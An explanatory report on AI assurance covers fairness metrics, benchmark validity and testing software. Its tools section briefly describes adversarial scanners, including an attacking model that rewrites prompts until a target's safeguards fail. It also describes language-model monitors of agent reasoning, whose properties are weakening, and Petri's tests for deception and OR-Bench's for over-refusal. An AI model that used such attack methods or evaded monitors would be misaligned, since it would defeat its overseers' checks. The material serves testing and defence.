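# Practical assurance tools for AI engineers and the gap between AI principles and practice

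## What is AI assurance, and how does it differ from a set of principles?

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system and showing others, with evidence, that it has the properties its makers claim. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three activities: measuring (gathering data on how a system performs), evaluating (judging its risks and effects, often against a standard or regulation) and communicating the result to the people who must decide whether to trust the system.

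A principle is a general statement of what AI should be, such as "fair" or "transparent", with no method attached. The British government has five: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress. An engineer who accepts all five still has to work out what to measure, how to measure it, and what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

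The same guidance gives an illustrative case of a growing company that has trained an AI system to sift job applicants and wants to know whether it is biased. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access, and measures which applicants the system passes. The auditor finds that it favours applicants from a certain area, which matters because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, and then helps the developers to reduce the bias. The principle of fairness applied from the start, but the company learned about the bias only when the auditor compared outcomes.

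### Principles, frameworks, tools and standards

Several kinds of document and instrument sit between a principle and a measurement, and writers do not label them consistently. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 220 tools, draws a usable distinction between frameworks and tools. A framework is a conceptual structure that organises principles and high-level strategy, covering the "what" and the "why". A tool is a practical instrument that covers the "how", such as software that compares error rates between groups, a questionnaire, a template for documenting a dataset, or a step-by-step procedure. The review excluded works whose advice went no further than "organizations should consider fairness".

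Readers can't reliably tell from a document's title whether it is a tool or a set of principles. Kuehnert and colleagues count the US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework as a tool because it contains questions and procedures that an auditor can follow.

A standard is an agreed way of doing something, negotiated by experts in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The UK government distinguishes five kinds, four of which apply to the applicant-sifting case. Terminology standards define "bias", measurement standards provide methods for detecting it, process standards cover how the company manages its AI work, and performance standards help to settle how much bias, if any, is acceptable. The fifth kind covers interfaces and system architecture. The government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *The five elements*,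 a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), similarly treats suitable criteria as a necessary part of any assurance engagement because they give the assessor a frame of reference. Without an agreed limit, an auditor who finds a gap between two groups of applicants can report it but cannot say whether the system passes.

### The lifecycle and the people in it

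The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from deciding to build a system to monitoring it after release. Kuehnert and colleagues divide it into nine stages. The right-hand column below illustrates them with invented details about a system that sifts applicants.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | The organisation asks what problem the system should solve and whether AI would improve on current practice | Would a machine sift better than the recruiters do now? |
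| Problem formulation | The team turns the business need into technical choices | "Suitable applicant" becomes "resembles people we interviewed before" |
| Data collection | The team selects, samples and labels data | Old applications arrive along with the old recruiters' preferences |
| Data processing | The team cleans the data and constructs the model's inputs | Someone decides to keep the home address |
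| Statistical modelling | The team chooses a type of model and how to fit it | The model learns that some addresses predict an interview |
| Testing | The team checks that the system runs correctly on varied inputs | Can it read a CV with an unusual layout? |
| Validation | The team compares performance with the criteria for release | Is the gap in pass rates within the limit? |
| Deployment | The organisation places the model inside a larger decision process | Do recruiters see every applicant, or only those who passed? |
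| Monitoring | The organisation records the system's behaviour over time and responds | Pass rates drift as new kinds of applicant appear |

In this version the fault comes to light at validation, but it entered with the data and survived the decision to keep addresses. An assessor who looks only at the finished model may find the symptom and miss the cause. ("Validation" has a further use in this field: checking that a tool is itself usable, or does what its makers promise.)

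Kuehnert and colleagues also define six roles, which they take from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leaders set the organisation's goals and policies. Designers, who include product managers and compliance experts, turn those goals into a technical problem. Developers prepare data and train models. Deployers check how the model performs beyond its training and test data, pilot it and fit it into existing systems. End-users, here the recruiters, work with the output. Impacted communities are the people the system affects, here the applicants, and those who speak for them.

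The same person may design, develop and deploy an AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven people involved with a public agency's housing tool, and three of them held all three roles. In policy writing, "deployer" usually means the organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the underlying model. That meaning is more useful here because so many organisations are now deployers in this sense.

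### The engineer who did not train the model

The developers in this scheme are data engineers, modellers, data scientists and software engineers who train a model for a specified task. That describes the applicant sifter well, but not a software engineer who builds the same product by sending each CV, with written instructions, to another company's large language model (a model that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply). Both are AI engineers in 2026, and the second case is common. The British trade association techUK writes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, "Most organisations don't build AI, they buy it".

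For this engineer, another firm has already collected and processed the data and done most of the modelling. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, says that outsiders can see few of the details of how those developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. The product can also change after the engineer has tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

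The engineer does control the system around the model. The UK government illustrates the difference with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that uses it. Someone building on a bought model still decides whether AI suits the task, what instructions and data the model receives, how to test the whole application, what score is good enough, and what a human does with the output. They can't make any of these decisions from the supplier's test results for the model. Many published tools are also of limited help, since Kuehnert and colleagues found them concentrated on data and modelling, the stages this engineer never sees.

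### Who does the checking

Assurance also varies with who carries it out. In first-party assurance, an organisation assesses its own system. In second-party assurance, the assessor has an interest as a user or customer, as when a hospital examines a diagnostic product before buying it. In third-party assurance, the assessor is independent of both the organisation and its users or customers.

Definitions of a third party differ in how independent the assessor must be. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The UK government's definition, which concerns formal checks of conformity with a standard, requires someone who is independent of the product and has no interest in it as a user. A company's internal audit department could meet the first definition but would fail the second, so to judge a claim of "third-party assurance", a buyer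 needs to know which definition the seller is using.

Accountants emphasize who relies on the result. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009), an international auditing glossary, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner's conclusion raises the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". By this definition, an engineering team that tests its own product for its own information is doing useful work but not yet providing assurance.

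### Audit and assurance

Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit, a distinction they say they borrow from business accounting. In their account, audits examine outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance examines both outcomes and the processes that produced them, throughout the whole lifecycle. They also describe audits as more punitive and focused on finding failures to comply, whereas assurance involves working with the team to reduce risks. They treat an audit as one large element of assurance, and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole.

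Accounting supports only part of this. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), an audit of past financial information is an assurance engagement that gives "reasonable" assurance, and a review is one that gives "limited" assurance. An audit is therefore a kind of assurance, as Kim and colleagues also hold, but it differs from other kinds in how much confidence its conclusion supports, not in timing or tone. The three differences are better read as a proposal for how people in AI should use the words "audit" and "assurance".

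Others distinguish audit from assurance differently. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover a company's governance and security practices as well as its models, and continue throughout development and deployment. They therefore include nearly everything that Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" as accountants do, to grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, surveyed assessment methods in *AI assurance?* (2023) and found no common vocabulary in the field. It describes audits as external scrutiny that usually comes after a system is in use, though they may also examine processes. In the applicant-sifting case, the auditor conducting the "bias audit" also stays to help fix the problems. Treating audit as one technique within assurance fits most of these usages. Before relying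 on either word, a reader needs to know what the assessor examined, when, and on whose behalf.

### How researchers first described the gap

By 2019, many organizations had published principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies and government agencies had each issued a little over a fifth. The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

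On closer reading, Jobin and colleagues found that the documents disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. On transparency, for instance, the documents variously recommended disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and investments in AI. Some of the advice conflicted. Larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Only three of the 84 documents were aimed specifically at developers or designers, although many others addressed several audiences.

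Morley, Floridi and colleagues argued in *From What to How* (2019) that the emerging consensus on principles had supplied the "what" of AI ethics, and that developers now needed the "how". They cited a survey by Miller and Coldicott in which 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions. Their typology of available tools and methods was meant to help developers apply ethics at each stage of building a machine-learning system. They also warned that if developers lacked practical guidance, organisations could make misleading claims about how ethical their products are ("ethics bluewashing") or do less ethical work wherever they saw little return in it ("ethics shirking").

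Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that principles are a strong enough foundation for ethical AI. The popular AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but he argued that those work for doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty to act in his or her interest. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
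- **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has revised its account of the good doctor over centuries, often after atrocities. Software engineers have short, theoretical codes, and no single person may fully understand the system they build.
- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Medicine has ethics committees, accreditation, precedents and peer review. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly studied them in universities, away from commercial pressure.
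- **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whom a professional society expels can generally go on working.

The argument about methods is the most fundamental. "Fairness" has several reasonable meanings that lead to different requirements, so choosing one is itself a moral decision. Agreeing that a system should be fair doesn't justify any particular test of fairness. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement needs its own justification, and Mittelstadt saw developers making these choices with no guide to follow.

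He also had some evidence that written codes of ethics change little on their own. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Evidence from other occupations suggested that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

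Defenders of principles reply that this account overlooks how principles shape the way people see a problem and which solutions they consider. Medical schools teach "do no harm" for this reason, even though it is too obvious to inform a doctor and too broad to settle a hard case. Rules cannot foresee every decision, and people who resent a rule tend to do only what its wording requires. When a patient must sign a consent form, a doctor who believes that "doctor knows best" will just get the signature, while one who believes in patients' autonomy will make sure the patient understands the treatment. On this view, principles and regulation need each other, and principles such as fairness and explainability could change an engineering culture that prizes efficiency and scale.

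The mechanism is plausible and fits the evidence on codes, since culture was one of the two conditions under which codes had an effect, though enforcement was the other. The medical history also does not clearly show that principles succeed by themselves. According to Mittelstadt, the turn towards patients' rights followed the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, and it came with the Nuremberg Code and an American statute. The defence of principles includes no measurement of a software team that adopted them and then built differently. Its supporters also concede that principles cannot govern AI without rules, so Mittelstadt's main conclusion stands. But they do give a reason to expect that engineers will use a tool grudgingly if they do not share its purpose.

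The UK government has begun to develop some of what Mittelstadt found missing, but its plan covers the people who assess AI, not the engineers who build it. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) instead sets out to create a profession of AI assessors, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. The government judged a regulated professional body premature and described the technical standards for AI systems and for assurance as still developing. BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, has since taken the lead on professionalisation.

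## How is a principle turned into something an engineer can test?

To test a system against a principle, someone has to say what the principle means for that system (the property), choose a number to stand for it (the metric), set the value at which the system passes or fails (the threshold), find data to compute the metric from, and decide what to do about the result.

A hypothetical American employer uses an AI screener to choose applicants for interview. In one month, 400 people from group A and 200 from group B apply. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. The screener selects 160 people from A and 60 from B.

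### From the word to the decision

A company's leaders adopt the principle of fairness, or a government adopts it for them. The principle does not specify whom the company should treat fairly, or in what respect.

**Property.** Designers usually choose which property to require. They could require the screener to select both groups at the same rate, to select *qualified* people from both groups at the same rate, or to treat similar individuals alike whatever their group. Researchers often rush this step. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) criticises work on fairness for focusing on how to compute a measure before defining what unfairness means in the setting. In this example, the designers choose equal selection rates.

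**Metric.** The developers choose the selection ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's:

selection ratio = (60 ÷ 200) ÷ (160 ÷ 400) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

They could instead have subtracted one selection rate from the other and reported a gap of ten percentage points. The choice matters more when few people are selected. With selection rates of 4% and 3%, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be one percentage point.

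Regulators sometimes supply the **threshold**. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and are now abandoning, a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The screener's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, so it fails. The choice of 0.8 rather than 0.7 or 0.9 does not follow from the idea of fairness.

**Test data.** Developers or auditors decide which months and which jobs to include, and how to establish who belongs to which group. They also need enough applicants. One month is only a sample of the screener's behaviour, and a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio:

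standard error of the logarithm = √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/160 − 1/400) ≈ 0.124

interval = exp(ln 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.124) ≈ 0.59 to 0.96

The interval excludes 1, so there is fair evidence that the screener selects the two groups at different rates. But it includes 0.8, so the data are not enough to tell whether the gap is large enough to break the rule. Four more selections from group B would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. If the true ratio were 0.75, the employer would need roughly 8,500 applicants, fourteen times as many as it had, for the interval to exclude 0.8, and many employers will never have that many.

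Leaders, or whoever deploys the system, decide whether to withdraw the screener, have recruiters check its rejections, or keep it running while they collect more data. Waiting harms group B's applicants if the screener is unfair, while withdrawing it harms the company if the screener was acceptable. Leaders can't use a threshold to decide who should bear that risk, and a threshold constrains the company very little if someone picks it after seeing the result. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the British government's technology department, accordingly defines performance testing as a check against "predetermined quantitative requirements or benchmarks".

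### The same screener passes another test

Suppose the employer now finds out which applicants were qualified. The screener selected 150 of the 200 qualified applicants in group A and 60 of the 80 in group B.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ applicants | 160 ÷ 400 = 40% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
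| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% | 0 ÷ 120 = 0% |
| Positive predictive value | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 150 ÷ 160 = 94% | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% |

Equal opportunity is the criterion that qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

Both rates are 75%, so the screener passes. (This result is uncertain too. With so few qualified applicants, the true rates could differ by about eleven percentage points in either direction.)

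Both results are correct, and they describe the same screener. The selection rates differ partly because 50% of group A is qualified but only 40% of group B is, and partly because the screener let through ten unqualified people from A. The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by also letting through four unqualified people from B. The screener would then satisfy both the four-fifths rule and equal opportunity, but it would be slightly less accurate. An engineer told only to raise the ratio to 0.80 might make this change.

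### Why some criteria cannot hold together

The best-known dispute over such criteria concerns COMPAS, software that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were true. She also showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect rating that is equally accurate for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

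ProPublica was asking for error rate balance, which means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Northpointe was defending predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values (PPV). Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend or, in the hiring case, who are qualified. In a group of *N* people, a tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging gives Chouldechova's formula:

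FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, any tool that wrongly flags some people but has equal PPV and equal FNR across the two groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

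The formula also fits the adjusted screener. Once the employer lets through four unqualified people from group B, both groups have a PPV of 94% and an FNR of 25%. The false positive rates are then 5% in A and 3.3% in B, and they cannot be equal while both groups keep that PPV and FNR. They would be equal if the screener rejected every unqualified applicant, which would raise the PPV to 100% in both groups.

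*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions, calibration, requires scores to match actual rates in each group, so that, for example, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are positive cases. The other two require the average score of positive cases to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of negative cases. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

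A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate *p*. If positive cases score *y* on average and negative cases score *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. With the screener's base rates of 50% and 40%, *x* would have to equal both (1 − *y*) and two-thirds of (1 − *y*). That is possible only with perfect prediction, where *y* is 1 and *x* is 0.

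Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to satisfying all three conditions only when its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human recruiters doesn't avoid the problem.

These proofs rule out particular combinations of fairness criteria. They don't show that fairness is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. The screener satisfies equal opportunity, and another could satisfy equal selection rates. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend which condition to give up. An engineer asked to make a system "fair" therefore has to ask in return which mistake matters most here, and to whom. A false negative harms a qualified applicant who gets no interview. A low PPV wastes the recruiters' time. Unequal selection rates may keep a group out of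 an occupation, and Chouldechova considers equal rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime. Computing every metric and reporting the ones that pass doesn't answer the question, since almost any system will pass something if there are enough criteria.

### Does the metric measure what it names?

The example so far assumes that the employer knows who is qualified, but the employer can't observe this directly. Suppose the "qualified" label really means "resembles people whom our recruiters interviewed in the past". The matching 75% rates would then show only that the screener is equally good in both groups at finding the people the old recruiters liked. If those recruiters underrated group B, the 40% base rate is too low and the equal opportunity result means little.

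Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it names. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as intelligence and personality, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it into the study of fairness in computer systems. They distinguish a construct (an abstract quality such as "risk" or "need") from its operationalisation (the observable data that stand in for it). They argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between the two.

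One of their cases is a set of American healthcare models meant to select the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. Many of these models instead predict which patients will cost the most. Black patients have had less access to care, so they have cost less than white patients who were equally ill. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this problem. COMPAS has a similar weakness because it counts a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

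Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They then divide validity into seven aspects, and the table shows how each applies to the screener's label.

| Aspect | Question about the label "qualified" |
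|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to someone who knows the job? |
| Content validity | Does the label cover what the job needs, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a measure already shown to be valid, such as a good work-sample test? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it should not, such as home address? |
| Predictive validity | Do "qualified" people go on to do well on measures that played no part in the label? |
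| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what we have good reason to believe, for instance that relevant training helps? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants, and to the workforce, if the employer uses it? |

No measure fully passes all of these tests, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that needs argument. Employers have long faced something close to the content question under American civil rights law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), phrases it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

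### Benchmarks for language models

The engineer who builds the screener on a bought language model usually starts from someone else's measurements. These are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method. The qualities they are named after, such as "reasoning", "bias" and "safety", are constructs too.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them by keyword and with an automated screen, and had 29 experts read and code the rest. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical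 tests to compare results.

These numbers call for caution because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that without a statistical test, readers can't tell whether a reported difference is real or noise.

The review examined what benchmark designers wrote, while *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined how benchmarks behave by running 53 models on 56 of them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, did agree, but benchmarks of different capabilities agreed almost as well, so the separate names may not refer to separate abilities. Benchmarks that shared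 a safety label often agreed weakly or not at all. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or a language model acting as judge, was about twice as strong a predictor of which benchmarks resembled each other as the concept they were meant to measure.

The most relevant finding for the screener is that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. An employer that relies on it to choose a model for sifting applicants may be selecting for good reasoning and learning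 little about bias.

Two sound benchmarks could also rank models differently if safety consists of several loosely related things, and Desai and colleagues do not treat low correlation as proof of poor construction. Their method can support a benchmark's label as well. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any alternative they tried.

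*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) isolated one source of disagreement between benchmarks, the scorer, which consists of the judging model, its instructions and its scale. The study used five benchmarks of harmful answers, all with categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI providers. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and the scorers from all five benchmarks judged every answer. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer counted 97% of answers as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counted 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful detail.

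A threshold such as "no more than 15% unsafe" is meaningful only if the scorer is named. Changing the scorer moved results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison only suggestive because it covers just 13 models. Rankings held steady for the safest and least safe models but shifted in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places. Benchmark results correlated much more strongly for fraud (0.84 on average) than for privacy (0.29). A single benchmark therefore gives weaker support to a developer's claim that a model protects privacy than to a claim about fraud.

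Researchers can combine many imperfect benchmarks into a single measure of capability, much as psychologists combine test questions. But in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the standard statistical methods for doing this largely measure a model's size, because bigger models tend to do better on everything. His method accounts for size separately and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately. It may help researchers compare models, but an employer would still need evidence about its own applicants.

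### Are these technical choices at all?

Some people think the choices involved in turning a principle into a test are political, and that presenting them as engineering hides who makes them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about what defendants are owed rather than about formulas, since error rate balance and predictive parity express different ideas of what that is. They also argue that conducting the dispute in mathematics shut out the people with most at stake. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) argues that people in organisations who share a commitment to responsible AI may disagree about what it requires of them, and that their institutions shape how they interpret it.

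The history of the four-fifths rule supports this view. NT Lakis' *opm removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* recounts that four US agencies adopted the guidelines behind the rule in 1978, and that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach was inconsistent with the civil rights statute they were meant to serve. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 and that employers remain liable under the statute for practices with an unjustified disparate impact. The Justice Department's conclusion was legal and was not prompted by new evidence about hiring tests, and the vote does not change whom a screener with a ratio of 0.75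 selects.

The usual reply accepts most of this and treats writing the choices down as part of assurance. In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the company Synoptix calls for an argument that can be traced from low-level evidence to high-level claims. Without one, it argues, teams collect technical checks that never connect to the principles they endorsed. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark designers to justify each decision they make between defining a concept and making a claim about it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want developers to fix their protocol in advance and publish which judging model and version they used, along with the instructions, the scale, the threshold and the other protocols they considered.

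For the screener, such a record would state that the company chose equal selection rates over equal opportunity, who approved that choice and why, how the employer decided who was qualified, and what it had agreed to do if the interval included the threshold. Applicants would still have no vote on these decisions, and the two 75% figures alone would give them nothing to object to. If the employer also published the 0.75 ratio and the meaning of "qualified", a rejected applicant or an auditor would have a starting point for a challenge.

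## What testing software can engineers run, and what does a pass mean?

Once a team has decided what to measure and what result counts as a failure, free software can do much of the measuring. The main kinds of tool differ in what the engineer supplies and what the tool returns.

| Kind of software | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness library | Decisions, true outcomes and each person's group | Code computes selection and error rates for each group | Rates, gaps and ratios |
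| Evaluation harness | Test cases with target answers or marking guidance | Code sends each case to a model or application and scores the reply | A score and a log of every exchange |
| Adversarial scanner | Access to a model or application, and a choice of attack types | Code sends hostile prompts and checks the replies for signs of failure | A list of the attacks that worked, and how often |
| Auditing agent | A plain description of a situation or behaviour to explore | One AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and another judges the result | Scored transcripts |
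| Monitor | Live inputs, outputs and actions | Fixed rules or another model check them while people use the system | Alerts, blocked actions and failure rates over time |

### Fairness libraries

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which began at IBM, can calculate the applicant screener's metrics in a few lines of code. The engineer supplies three columns: whether the screener selected each person, whether that person was qualified, and the person's group. Either library returns the selection ratio of 0.75 and the matching true positive rates of 75%. Neither requires access to the model, so both work for a screener built on a bought model. The engineer still has to choose the metric and find a sound label for "qualified".

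Both libraries also include methods for narrowing a gap by reweighting the training data, constraining the model while it trains, or adjusting its decisions afterwards. Someone who bought the model can usually only adjust its decisions. Federal law limits how American employers can do this, because it forbids them to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

### Evaluation harnesses

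Inspect is a free test harness from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Each evaluation has a dataset of inputs and targets, a solver that answers each input, and a scorer that marks the answers. The solver can make a single call to a model or run an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer can compare text or have another model grade the answer.

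In a sample test from UK AISI, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model being tested must say where she will look for it. The target is "pantry". A grading model checks whether the answer agrees with the target, so "in the pantry, where she put it" also counts as correct. For the applicant screener, the dataset would contain CVs with the right decision for each, and the solver would be the whole application, including its instructions and the code that extracts text from each CV.

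Test harnesses also have faults. The latest release listed in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) is version 0.3.287, of 31 October, and at least eleven versions came out that month. One fixed two scorers that had given full marks whenever the target answer reduced to an empty string. Another changed the order in which some tests present text and images, with a warning that scores may change when the tests are rerun. An engineer who compares this month's score with last month's needs to know which harness version produced each.

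Project Moonshot does a similar job with less programming. It comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through an example in which the user connects an application, picks a set of tests called "Data Disclosure", supplies a key for the model that will act as judge, chooses how many prompts to send, and gets a grade from A to E. IMDA also offers a version that runs inside a software build pipeline, so a team can repeat the tests whenever it changes the code.

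### Scanners, auditing agents and monitors

Adversarial scanners look for ways to make a system misbehave. NVIDIA's garak runs a library of known attack types and uses detectors to check the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that security teams can use to build their own tests, including attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. Some newer methods use an attacking model that writes a prompt, scores the reply and revises the prompt until the target's safeguards fail. A clean report means the scanner found no failures with the attacks it tried, which is only weak evidence that the system would resist new ones.

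Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour in a more open-ended way. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that finds evidence of fraud in its employer's files. An auditing model then plays the user, invents the files and the tools' responses, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judging model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from one named behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often it occurs. Both tools find failures that nobody thought to write a test for. However, the rates they produce describe the invented scenarios, and how often a scenario appears in Petri or Bloom doesn't show how often it arises in real use.

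A monitor checks the system after release. For the screener, a simple monitor would track each group's selection rate weekly and alert someone when the ratio fell below the threshold. For agents that can take actions, the monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Such a monitor can block an action before it causes harm. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and Taylor and colleagues find that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in the newest models.

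### What Singapore's Starter Kit contains

An engineer with all this software still has to decide which tests to run. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for testing whole applications before release, is one of the most detailed public guides to choosing them. The first draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. Version 1.0, released in January 2026 after a public consultation, adds bias in decision making and renames data disclosure "data leakage".

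| Risk | What testers check in the output | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Are answers correct and based on the right sources? Does the application cope with questions outside its subject? | The search step that fetches documents for the model |
| Bias in decision making | Do results differ between groups? Does a decision change when only a name or other attribute changes? | The model, its standing instructions and the input filters |
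| Undesirable content | What kinds of harmful text appear, how often, and how easily? Does the application refuse harmless requests? | Filters and standing instructions |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data comes out, how often, and how easily? Does the application withhold too much? | Filters and standing instructions |
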